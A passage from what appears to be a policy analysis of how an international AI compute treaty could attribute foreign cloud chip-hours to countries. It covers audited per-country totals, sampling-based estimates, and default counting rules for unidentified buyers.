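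**Audited national totals.** Each provider could instead report one figure per customer country, and an auditor could check it against the provider's invoices and logs. Other governments would see that C's providers sold 4 million chip-hours to A for development, but not which labs bought them. The reported sales also have to fit within the total compute performed on C's chips, which inspectors can measure separately. That prevents a provider from inventing compute, but not from assigning a sale to the wrong country. If a provider doesn't know who its customers are, its totals will be wrong even when the audit finds that they match its records.

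An auditor could investigate a random sample of calls in depth. Suppose it draws 1,000 calls from C's 30 million chip-hours of foreign sales, with each call's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and finds that 133 were development use by A's labs. The estimate is then 4 million chip-hours, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 million. That range is smaller than in the example with unidentified traffic, and the auditor can afford to order ownership reports on 1,000 buyers but not on millions.

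The margin of error accounts only for chance in which calls are sampled. If a sampled call came from a false account that the auditor couldn't trace, sampling more calls would not help. The auditor would also need to see some customers' prompts, or ask those customers what they did with the answers.

Some traffic will stay unidentified under any of these methods, so the treaty needs a default rule for counting it. It could divide this traffic among customer states in proportion to their identified purchases. But country A's total would then include compute used by other countries' hidden buyers, and if a lab in A concealed its purchases, most of that compute would count toward other countries' totals.

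Counting unidentified foreign sales twice toward the host's total seems better, because its providers choose whether to sell to people they can't identify. In the example, this would add 3 million chip-hours to C's total, raising it from 100 million to 103 million, above its limit. C's providers could then demand names from their resellers, or sell less to the ones that refused. If A's labs were the real buyers, their purchases would still be missing from A's total and D would not have an accurate count of them, but C would no longer gain by leaving a customer's name blank.

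The treaty could use a similar default for purpose, treating every large purchase by a company that trains models as development use unless the company showed otherwise. This would overcount development use by labs whose engineers use foreign APIs for office work, and would miss a lab that bought through an unrelated firm. But the provider would only have to know whether its customer trained models, not read the prompts.
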